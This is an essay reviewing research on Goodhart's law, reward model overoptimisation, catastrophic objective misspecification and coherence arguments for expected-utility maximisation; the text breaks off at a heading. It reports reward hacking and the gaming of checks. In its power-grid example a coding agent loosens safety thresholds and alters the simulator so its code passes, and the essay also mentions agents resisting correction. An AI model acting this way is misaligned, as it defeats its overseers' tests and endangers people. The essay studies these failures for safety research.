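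In the normal example, the correction multiplies each score by σ²/(σ² + τ²). If values and errors have equal variance, this halves each score. The winner of 100 options then scores 3.55 on average, so the agent expects an average value of 1.77, which matches the average it gets. The agent has already taken every score into account, so learning that an option came first doesn't change its estimate. If the agent knows that all 100 options are worth 0, then σ² = 0, and it expects the winner to be worth 0.

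The correction doesn't change the agent's choice when true values and errors are normally distributed and every score is equally noisy, but it can in other cases. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1. One option scores 2 with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and another scores 3 with an error standard deviation of 2. The corrected values are 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6 and 3 × 1/5 = 0.6, so the agent chooses the option with the lower score. With power-law errors, it prefers a score of 2 to a score of 100. An ideal maximiser of the true objective therefore limits its own trust in extreme scores, and the optimiser's curse is a fault in the estimates rather than in the rule.

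All of this requires a good prior. In the coin example, an agent that believes boxes average 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5, expects about 49 coins in the box labelled 60, so it takes the certain 50. If it believed the average was 48 instead, it would expect about 51 coins, open the box and get 45.

An agent can sometimes estimate the prior from the scores themselves. In the normal example, the variance of the scores is σ² + τ². If the agent knows that τ² = 1 and finds that 100 scores have a variance of about 1, it can infer that the options hardly differ in value and ignore the apparent winner. Statisticians call this kind of approach hierarchical modelling, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper uses it. The agent still needs to know the size and distribution of its errors. Suppose τ is 1 but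 the agent thinks it is 0.5. The scores have a variance of 2, so it attributes 0.25 of this to errors and 1.75 to real differences in value. It then expects each option to be worth 87.5% of its score instead of 50%, so it expects about 3.10 from the winner of 100 options and gets 1.77 on average. If it thinks the errors are normal when they follow a power law, it makes the wrong choice as well as the wrong estimate, because it treats the most extreme score as the best evidence.

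Researchers in AI safety have become more pessimistic about the Bayesian correction. *Embedded Agency* (2019) described regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest kind to beat: "just use Bayes!" Abram Demski, who had made this claim, withdrew it in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), concluding that Bayes' rule doesn't fully beat even the regressional kind. *AISC team report*, on limited forms of optimisation, gives practical reasons. Priors are hard to specify, and an agent may not have the computing power to apply them exactly. The actions that look best also tend to be unlike those for which designers have data about the true value, so the agent has to rely on its prior where nobody has been able to check it. Stuart Armstrong's *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* adds that if an agent is uncertain between several objectives that all omit something people care about,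 it may sacrifice that thing completely.

A second measurement can help even when the agent has no prior. Garrabrant suggests choosing an option with one measure and estimating its value with another whose errors are independent of the first's. Machine-learning researchers do this when they set aside some data to test a finished model. Selection doesn't inflate the second estimate, but once the agent starts selecting on the second measure as well, that estimate also becomes too high.

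The correction also requires the agent to treat its score as evidence about something else. If designers make a fixed proxy the agent's utility function, the agent has nothing to correct. The fault then lies in the utility function, as in the example of the two trains, and better estimates only help the agent find the places where the proxy is wrong.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth presents this as a dilemma for anyone who applies decision theory. A utility function that includes everything we value is too complicated to write down, but a simple one will eventually mislead an agent that maximises it. Neth points out that satisfying the axioms of decision theory doesn't help, since an agent could satisfy all of them and still kill everyone. The next section examines the conditions under which the damage from an incomplete objective can be catastrophic.

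### Overoptimised reward models

Companies that train language models often use a fixed proxy of this kind, called a reward model. It is a neural network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers then optimise the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is an early systematic study measuring what happens when this optimisation goes too far.

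Human judgements were too expensive for the experiment, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself to raise the proxy score. As optimisation increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score first rose and then fell.

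They measured optimisation by the KL divergence, which shows how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α represents the initial gain and β the loss from overoptimisation. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times what it was at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 and found its predictions accurate.

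Normally distributed errors can't explain the decline, because with such errors the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the initial gap between the two scores to regressional Goodhart and most of the later fall in the gold score to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy may score longer answers higher at any length, and optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length doesn't improve them.

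One sample question in the paper was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score. Among a hundred, the highest-scoring answer was about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, it was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions, and the gold model is an imperfect measure of answer quality.

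Several other results are useful to designers:

- Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies did little better than chance.
- A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
- Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so the same KL limit means different things for different methods.

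Gao and colleagues also calculated the benefit of training a new reward model on fresh comparisons during optimisation. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances from each round can be added together, dividing optimisation into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd ln k. This reduces the loss from overoptimisation, but the regressional part of the problem remains.

Later experiments have found similar curves in other settings, including direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model to act as the proxy. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences are used as the standard of quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic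 curve. Adding a correction for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had found no simple law for the effect of more data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold increase in data. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), but for the larger ones √(log M) fitted better in the tests on noiseless labels.

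Their explanation uses the same mathematics as the optimiser's curse. The highest of n normal variables grows roughly as √(2 ln n). M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers, so no optimisation method can have a larger expected gain than picking the best of those answers. A KL limit of K puts a second ceiling on the expected gain, and this ceiling grows as √K. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should raise K in proportion to log M, since a lower limit wastes data and a higher one risks overoptimisation.

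This theory explains the height of the peak but not the fall after it. The proof assumes that the proxy is the posterior expectation of the true reward, so raising the proxy's average always raises the average true reward by the same amount. Real reward models are not estimated this carefully. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that combining several reward models, or scoring uncertain answers lower, reduces overoptimisation, though combining models does not eliminate it. Limiting the KL divergence can also fail if the reward errors are heavy-tailed.

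Using a gold model also hides any difference between the answers people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that was trained with human feedback to grasp a ball but learned only to look as if it was grasping it. A proxy that predicted those human judgements perfectly would still have rewarded this behaviour.

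## When an imperfect objective leads to catastrophe

An agent that maximises a flawed objective often does something silly and harmless. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) recounts the standard case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It got rewards at checkpoints, so it circled to collect them and never finished the race. Designers can usually repair this kind of failure, called reward hacking, by changing the objective and retraining the agent. Marklund and colleagues describe most published examples as benign. The boat couldn't affect anything outside its game, but an agent with a similar flaw in its objective could do more damage if it managed something valuable.

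### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, models a world with several attributes that people value, such as a video site's revenue and its users' well-being. More of each attribute is always better, but they all draw on the same limited resources. The agent's proxy objective includes only some of these attributes.

If the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could still increase its proxy score by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

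For example, suppose the designer of the video site cares about the sum of revenue and well-being, but the agent maximises revenue alone. Revenue starts at 0 and well-being at 10. If revenue is *a*, well-being can be at most 10 − *a*²/10.

| Revenue | Well-being | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |
| 30 | −80 | −50 |

The agent does some good until revenue reaches 5. By 10 it has cancelled all of that good, and beyond 10 the designer would have been better off without the agent. The size of the loss depends on how far well-being can fall. If well-being can't fall below 0, the agent stops at a revenue of 10 and the designer has lost nothing overall. If it can fall to −80, the agent continues to a revenue of 30. If it has no minimum, the loss is unlimited.

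Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can exceed any given amount under these conditions:

- The proxy omits at least one attribute that people value.
- People always want more of every attribute, and lowering one always makes room to raise another.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either physically impossible or worse than any level the designer might name. One way this can happen is that further gains in each attribute become less valuable or more costly.
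- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.
- The agent keeps optimising the same proxy as far as it can.

The paper's example has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The proxy includes two of them, and for each of the six possible pairs, the total eventually falls below its starting value.

In the published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, one referee objected that the paper's results depend heavily on the assumption that more is always better. Another doubted in 2020 that the model mattered in practice, because engineers built AI agents for specific, limited tasks. This second objection is weaker now that companies are building general-purpose agents.

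The paper also offers two remedies. One is for the agent to leave every omitted attribute as it found it, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But a referee pointed out that the world changes by itself. If the proxy omits the height of a growing tree, the agent would have to keep cutting the tree to keep its height constant.

The other remedy is to update the proxy while the agent works, so that it always contains the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. At a revenue of 2, a little more revenue is worth 2.5 times as much as the well-being it displaces. At a revenue of 5, the two are worth the same, and the designer should switch the agent off. This works only if the agent is slow enough for the designer to react and doesn't reduce well-being unless doing so raises revenue. The referee added that the designer would need to know the true objective to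 choose the right attributes, in which case they could give that objective to the agent.

### Two baselines for catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues study how much a designer would have to specify to be safe, a question that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result leaves open. They use the model from the first section, in which the agent maximises a proxy reward and the designer judges the result by the true reward. True rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the agent constructs the proxy from information that the designer passes on. Before choosing a policy, the agent learns the exact probability of each outcome under each policy.

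The proxy in this model scores only outcomes, so Marklund and colleagues call it a consequentialist objective. They contrast it with objectives that score the actions themselves, such as those used to train an agent to imitate people. The designer must finalise the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.

To distinguish catastrophes from results that are merely suboptimal, Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two baselines. The first is an uninformed policy, chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a random, untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. They call the expected true reward of the best such policy the contemporary value, because it roughly represents the world before anyone deploys an AI.

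The second baseline is an uninformed reward function. Suppose a superintelligent robot maximises the output of a random neural network that assigns a score to each camera image. It would rearrange the world to produce high-scoring images, and people would probably find the result terrible. The primordial value is the expected true reward from pursuing the best reward function of this kind. Marklund and colleagues set a threshold between the two baselines and call any expected performance below it catastrophic. A malicious agent could typically do far worse than the primordial value by minimising the true reward.

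Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy have since replaced the second baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026) calls it problematic because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would do, which isn't obvious. The new baseline is the value of a very simple sequence of states unrelated to the designer's preferences. In the building game Minecraft, this might mean filling the world with random blocks or only air. The player's city would be gone, but the result would still be better than a city the player detests, such as one full of giant spiders for someone with a phobia.

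The new definition also allows for degrees of catastrophe, measured by the share of the gap between the baselines that the agent loses. In one small example, the world without the agent is worth about 7.8 and the unrelated sequence is worth 0, so an agent that brings the value down to 3.9 has lost half of the gap, while a robot that knocks over a vase has lost almost none of it.

### How much a safe objective must convey

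The main theorem in Marklund and colleagues' March paper gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward function. It uses the KL divergence, which for two probability distributions P and Q is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical, and it grows as P gives more probability to results that are unlikely under Q. For two biased coins that land heads with probabilities t and b, it is

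D(t ‖ b) = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))

If t = 0.5 and b = 0.01, this comes to 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. The theorem states that a proxy with which the agent avoids catastrophe must carry at least

I ≥ (1/p) × D(t ‖ b)

bits of information about the true reward. Here t is the threshold for catastrophe and b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward from pursuing that unrelated goal. The remaining quantity, p, concerns what the agent can achieve. For each outcome, Marklund and colleagues take the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The largest of these averages is p.

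The paper's toy case makes the two factors easier to understand. The numbers here are only illustrative. Every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0, and 1% of outcomes are safe. The agent will be able to bring about only 1 in 1,000 outcomes, and the designer doesn't know which. A policy chosen at random has a 90% chance of leading to a safe outcome. The contemporary value is therefore 0.9 and the primordial value is 0.01. We set the threshold for catastrophe at 0.5.

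Now divide the outcomes at random into 1,000 groups and suppose that only one group will turn out to be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. Since any group could be the attainable one, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in at least half of them. An uninformed proxy would do so in only 1% of them. Raising this share from 1% to 50% takes at least D(0.5 ‖ 0.01) = 2.33 bits per group, or about 2,330 bits in total. (The toy case doesn't need the extra half standard deviation.)

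The share of outcomes that are attainable affects the total much more than the share that are safe. If only one outcome in a million were attainable, the minimum would rise to 2.3 million bits. If safe outcomes were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the number of bits needed per group would rise only from 2.33 to about 9. For comparison, the largest set of human-style comparisons in Aouad and colleagues' experiments had 300,000 entries, and each choice between two answers conveys at most one bit.

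### The agent that runs a power grid

Marklund and colleagues apply the theorem to a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and changes the simulator so that the code still passes. It scores extremely well on both measures while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. A less competent agent would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

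The company could forbid this trick once it had noticed it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. They estimate that describing one outcome, meaning a full record of future requests, data and logs, might take terabytes. Since any one outcome is unlikely to be attainable, the proxy would have to cover perhaps millions or billions of alternatives, and they consider that much information prohibitive.

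Each alternative may require far less than terabytes of information, though. Under the theorem, the designer only needs to help the agent find some safe future, not describe an exact one. If one future in a hundred is safe, finding one takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The amount approaches terabytes only if safe futures are extraordinarily rare among all possible records. They might be, since nearly every random sequence of data is nonsense, but much of the information needed to rule out nonsense would be about how the world works, which the agent can learn for itself.

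### Learning from similar cases

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned a blackout on Monday would be bad could infer nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Real preferences have far more structure, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. They prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and rewards are independent between groups. An agent can then generalise perfectly within a group. The bound keeps the same form, but p is now the probability that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group.

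They argue that grouping outcomes barely helps. Their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, which would make a group no easier to reach than a single outcome and leave the bound unchanged. This assumption is doubtful. If a group contains 10,000 ways for the grid to run normally for a year, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or over 99.99%. In the toy case, the minimum would then fall from about 2,330 bits to 2.33. The argument that safe objectives need an astronomical amount of information therefore depends on how outcomes are grouped, though a low minimum doesn't prove that such objectives are easy to specify.

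Language models also learn about human preferences without deliberate feedback. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that they absorb human values along with knowledge from the text they learn from. If he is right, designers start with far more information about preferences than a few hundred thousand comparisons provide. But this information makes the agent safer only if it affects what the agent pursues. An agent can know that people dislike blackouts and still maximise a score that counts only outages and test results. Heylighen also argues that no physical computer could calculate a realistic utility function, because too many variables interact. That doesn't rule out this danger, because such a score is easy to compute.

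A small mistake can have a terrible result even without independence. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states, which we can think of as a farm robot waiting for spring, sowing and harvesting. The rewards are 0 for waiting, −1 for sowing and 100 for harvesting. After each step of waiting, there is a 1% chance that the field is ready to sow. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, so a robot that sows and harvests whenever it can gets an average reward of 99/102, or about 0.97, per step.

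Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives sowing a reward of 5, because the designer values what sowing leads to. The robot can now get 5 per step by sowing forever, but only 105/102, or about 1.03, per step from the full cycle. It therefore never harvests, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst any policy can achieve. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common way of learning rewards from human choices can cause this mistake. People choose between short clips of behaviour partly because of what they expect to happen next, and the method treats that expectation as a reward for the behaviour itself. The theorem applies only to this three-state world, though they expect similar failures wherever the real goal is hard to reach often and a step towards it is easy to repeat.

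### Goldilocks' Law

In the power-grid example, a weak agent is safe and a very strong one is dangerous. Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent of intermediate strength can be better than either, and call this Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from P₀, a random choice among the best uninformed policies. It then chooses the probability distribution P over policies that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(P ‖ P₀)

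Here λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent behaves exactly as P₀ does, and as λ grows it gives more weight to the proxy and less to staying close to P₀. If the divergence uses natural logarithms, the solution multiplies each policy's original probability by e^(λ × proxy reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose P₀ gives equal probability to 1,000 policies. Of these, 500 have a true reward of 0.4 and 499 have a true reward of 0.6, and the proxy reward equals the true reward for all 999. The last policy is disastrous, with a true reward of −1 but a proxy reward of 1.

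| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of the disaster | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 8.8% | 0.44 |
| 20 | 85% | −0.77 |
| no limit | 100% | −1 |

Gentle pressure favours the 499 good policies over the 500 mediocre ones, and the benefit outweighs the extra risk. Stronger pressure concentrates on the one policy for which the proxy is most wrong. At λ = 5 the agent does better on average than an uninformed one but is eleven times as likely to cause the disaster, so a risk-averse designer might still prefer to leave it off.

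The theorem holds however little information the designer can convey, as long as the uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. Its proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. The noise averages zero and doesn't depend on the true reward, so a very slight preference for high proxy scores helps on average. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and λ exist, but not how to find them. A proxy that usually ranked worse policies above better ones would do harm at any pressure above zero.

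### Updating the objective during deployment

Weakening the agent also limits how useful it can be. Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting the agent keep learning what the designer wants after deployment. The designer can correct what they see it doing, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and look for evidence of people's wishes in its surroundings. Their theorem assumes that the proxy is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover such an agent.

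In the toy case, a designer who must fix the proxy in advance has to prepare for all 1,000 groups, which takes at least about 2,330 bits. If the agent first finds out which group is attainable and then asks about that one, the minimum falls to 2.33 bits. Similarly, the power grid's engineers wouldn't need a policy for every conceivable change to the software if the agent described each important change and waited for an answer.

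This depends on the agent explaining its plans honestly and letting people correct it. Some harm may also be irreversible by the time anyone notices it, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's updates only work if the agent acts slowly enough. The feedback can be misleading too. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that methods that infer goals from behaviour usually assume people act roughly optimally, but people may still be learning how to get what they want.

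### A general limit on optimisation

Maier and colleagues want developers to set a "principled limit" on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. They first argue that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective. The model may be unable to represent the ideal solution, its data are finite, and training stops before finding the best version. The objective also only imperfectly captures what the developer wants.

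Maier and colleagues then apply El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems, under which the effect of strong selection depends on the tails of the error distribution. Nobody can write down the true objective, so nobody can measure those tails or know in advance when further optimisation will become harmful. Maier and colleagues consider harmful optimisation a "plausible default" for general-purpose systems, since errors can grow in any of the many things the objective leaves out. They also expect capable agents to seek power and resist correction, which could make the damage irreversible. Developers could limit optimisation by stopping training early, with a safety margin, or by restricting the model's capacity.

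The argument has several weak points. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. If we don't know the tails, we can't rule out the harmful case, but we have no measurement showing that it is typical either. The first part of the argument also partly undermines the second, because a model that fails to find the best solution to its training objective is subject to less of the optimisation pressure that makes Goodhart's law dangerous. And Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models suffered less from overoptimisation, so limiting capacity could make overoptimisation worse if developers applied the limit to the reward model as well.

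The hardest problem is deciding where to set the limit. If developers can't tell where optimisation becomes harmful, they could set a limit too loose to prevent a disaster or so strict that it prevents most of the benefits. Gao and colleagues could predict how the gold score would change under stronger selection, but only because they had a gold model to measure it with. Developers can similarly test their systems against careful human judgements and stop when the results get worse. This won't catch every failure, because a grid with loosened safety thresholds may perform better in every test until it fails.

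## Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

Designers could try to avoid these dangers by building agents that don't maximise anything. A well-known argument in AI safety implies that this wouldn't last, because any agent that is capable enough will end up as a maximiser. Omohundro gave a version of it in 2007 and Yudkowsky later developed it. Researchers call it the coherence argument:

1. An agent that doesn't choose as if it were maximising expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in some situations. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.
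2. Sufficiently capable agents won't follow dominated strategies.
3. Sufficiently capable agents will therefore choose as if they were maximising expected utility.

People who make the argument usually add that such agents would pursue goals, gather resources and resist shutdown.

### The dean's contracts

The standard support for the claim about dominated strategies is a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but leave it worse off. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of an academic in 1955 whose dean has three contracts on his desk:

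- A: full professor at $5,000
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

She prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth a slightly lower salary. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 matters more to her than rank. She starts with contract A. The dean charges her $20 to swap it for C, then $20 to swap C for B, then $20 to swap B for A. She welcomes every trade, and at the end she has her original contract and $60 less.

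If she knew the dean's plan, she could escape. She would foresee that taking B leads to paying for A again, so she would swap A for C and stop there. Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. The dean first offers to let her keep A permanently for $20. If she refuses, he offers to exchange A for B, and if she refuses that too, he offers to exchange A for C. If she turns down all three offers, she keeps A and pays nothing. She works out what to do by starting from the last offer:

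| Offer | What she gets if she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Third: C | A | take C |
| Second: B | C | take B |
| First: A for $20 | B | pay $20 |

If she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays for a contract she could have kept for free. She has full information and reasons correctly, so Gustafsson blames her cyclic preferences. If her preferences would still be cyclic after a little money was added to each contract, a longer series of offers can lead her to pay over $1 million.

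### What the theorems cover

Cyclic preferences are only one way of failing to maximise expected utility. People often cite "coherence theorems" to show that every other way also leads to dominated strategies. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley (EJT) went through the usual candidates and found that none proves this.

- The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't cover what happens to agents that break their axioms.
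- Dutch book arguments show that if an agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, someone can offer it a set of bets that guarantees a loss. They restrict what the agent believes and leave its preferences alone.
- The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies. Roughly, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

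One commenter compared Thornley's claim that there are no coherence theorems to declaring that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because people dispute the theorems' assumptions. The commenter argued that the results are real theorems about coherence. Thornley replied that anyone may use the term "coherence theorem" more broadly, but that the claim that agents who don't maximise expected utility follow dominated strategies still lacks a proof.

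Money-pump arguments could fill the gap, though they need assumptions about how agents choose. Gustafsson gives such arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms all assume completeness, so they depend heavily on whether someone can exploit an agent with incomplete preferences.

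### The egg and the wedding album

Suppose an agent can have either a Fabergé egg or its long-lost wedding album, and has no preference between them. If it is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make it prefer the egg. If it would still have no preference with a dollar added to the egg or taken away, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. But it prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, so those two options must have different utilities. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the album would need the same utility as both.

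Yudkowsky replied to Thornley that an exploiter can swap two such goods in whichever direction helps to complete a money pump. The agent trades the egg for the album, since it doesn't prefer the egg. It then trades the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it doesn't prefer the album, and so ends up a dollar poorer than it started.

But the agent's preferences didn't require it to make both trades. Thornley suggests that it follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After trading the egg for the album, it would refuse to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar, which is worse than the egg it gave up. This refusal doesn't conflict with its preferences, because it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

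The policy would be harmful if it sometimes made the agent reject an option it preferred. Thornley proves that this never happens if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and the policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X. This goes against the agent's preferences only if Z is worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X. An agent that foresaw having to choose between two options worse than X would have kept X.

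The academic with cyclic preferences can't use this escape. If she refuses the dean's first two offers, she has turned down B. The policy then forbids C, which she likes less than B, so she has to keep A even though she prefers C. She avoids the $20 payment only by acting against her preferences. Money pumps are therefore a much better argument against cycles than against gaps.

Gustafsson has a second money pump for completeness that is meant to be unavoidable. It relies on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, under which the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once the agent holds the album, it can no longer get the original egg back, so accepting the reduced egg can't be irrational. But making both trades is irrational, so the first trade must have been the mistake. An agent must therefore keep the egg whenever the alternative is a later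 choice between the album and the reduced egg. Gustafsson uses this requirement to construct a case in which incomplete preferences force a loss.

Thornley replies that the coherence argument is a prediction about AI, so it depends on a different principle, that advanced agents won't in fact let past options affect their choices. An agent that follows his policy does let past options affect its choices, and has a good reason to. His reply seems right about the prediction. Even if Gustafsson is correct about what rationality requires, designers can build an agent that remembers what it has turned down.

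Thornley's policy prevents losses but can miss gains. Suppose the agent starts with the egg and knows that if it takes the album, it will then be able to swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. The policy allows it to keep the egg, because it has not turned anything down yet, but it could have had the egg and a dollar. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proposes a rule to prevent both losses and missed gains. The agent compares whole plans instead of single trades, and rules out any plan that is worse than another available one. Keeping the egg is worse than taking the album and then swapping it, so the agent either makes both trades or takes the album and keeps it.

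Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. The proofs cover choices under certainty and, with some conditions, under uncertainty. They require only that no preference cycle contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity. This is direct evidence against the coherence argument, because such an agent avoids dominated strategies without having a utility function.

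### Two people and a pizza

Even if an agent with incomplete preferences can't be exploited, it might do better with complete ones. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue this in *Why Not Subagents?* with the example of John and David, who have to share a pizza. From time to time someone offers to replace their pizza with another, and they accept only if both prefer the new topping.

| Topping | Utility for John | Utility for David |
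|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom even when they could reach pepperoni by switching to anchovy first.

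They could agree to give up these two vetoes. Suppose that over 100 evenings John's concession would turn 10 mushroom pizzas into anchovy, and David's would turn 20 anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. John would gain 30 units of utility in total, but David would gain 20 from the first change and lose 20 from the second, so he has no reason to agree. He would have a reason if his concession depended on a coin toss. On average, 10 mushroom pizzas would then become anchovy and 10 anchovy pizzas would become pepperoni. The net effect would be to replace 10 mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, and John and David would each gain 10 units.

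Wentworth and Lorell argue that an improvement of this kind is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank some third option against either. If no such trio exists, a utility function already fits the agent's preferences. They conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them, either through a contract between their parts or by modifying themselves.

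They also list weaknesses in the argument. John and David ignore the future when they trade but think ahead when they sign the contract, which is an odd combination, though it could describe a short-sighted agent with a far-sighted designer. The example also assumes the two men agree about which offers are likely. If they expect different offers, there may be no coin toss that both find acceptable.

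An agent that follows Petersen's rule doesn't need a contract, because it compares plans from the start and would reject the plan of vetoing everything. But its behaviour would look a lot like a maximiser's. If John and David can randomise, any plan that can't be improved for both of them at once maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. With equal weights, sausage scores 4, pepperoni 2.5, anchovy 2, mushroom 1.5 and cheese 0, which is the same complete ranking the contract produces.

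Wentworth made a similar objection in a comment on Petersen's post. As he understands the rule, the agent picks one of several acceptable plans at the start and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares this to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water.

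The two disagree mainly about what matters. In a single run, an observer may be unable to tell an agent with incomplete preferences from one that picked a utility function at random and then maximised it. Across many runs, the agent with incomplete preferences will choose differently in the same situation, even though its preferences haven't changed. Whether that difference is useful for safety is a separate question, which comes up again with designs that rely on incomplete preferences.

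Unexpected options can close some of the gaps. If an agent gives up the egg plus a dollar for the album and is then unexpectedly offered the plain egg, it has to refuse, because the plain egg is worse than what it turned down. It now acts as if it preferred the album. Petersen shows that this effect is limited when all the options fall into groups, such as eggs with various sums of money and albums with various sums of money, and the agent can rank options only within a group. If no chance events are involved, there will always be a set of options, with at least one from each group, among which the agent's choice remains arbitrary.

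### Is it worth being unexploitable?

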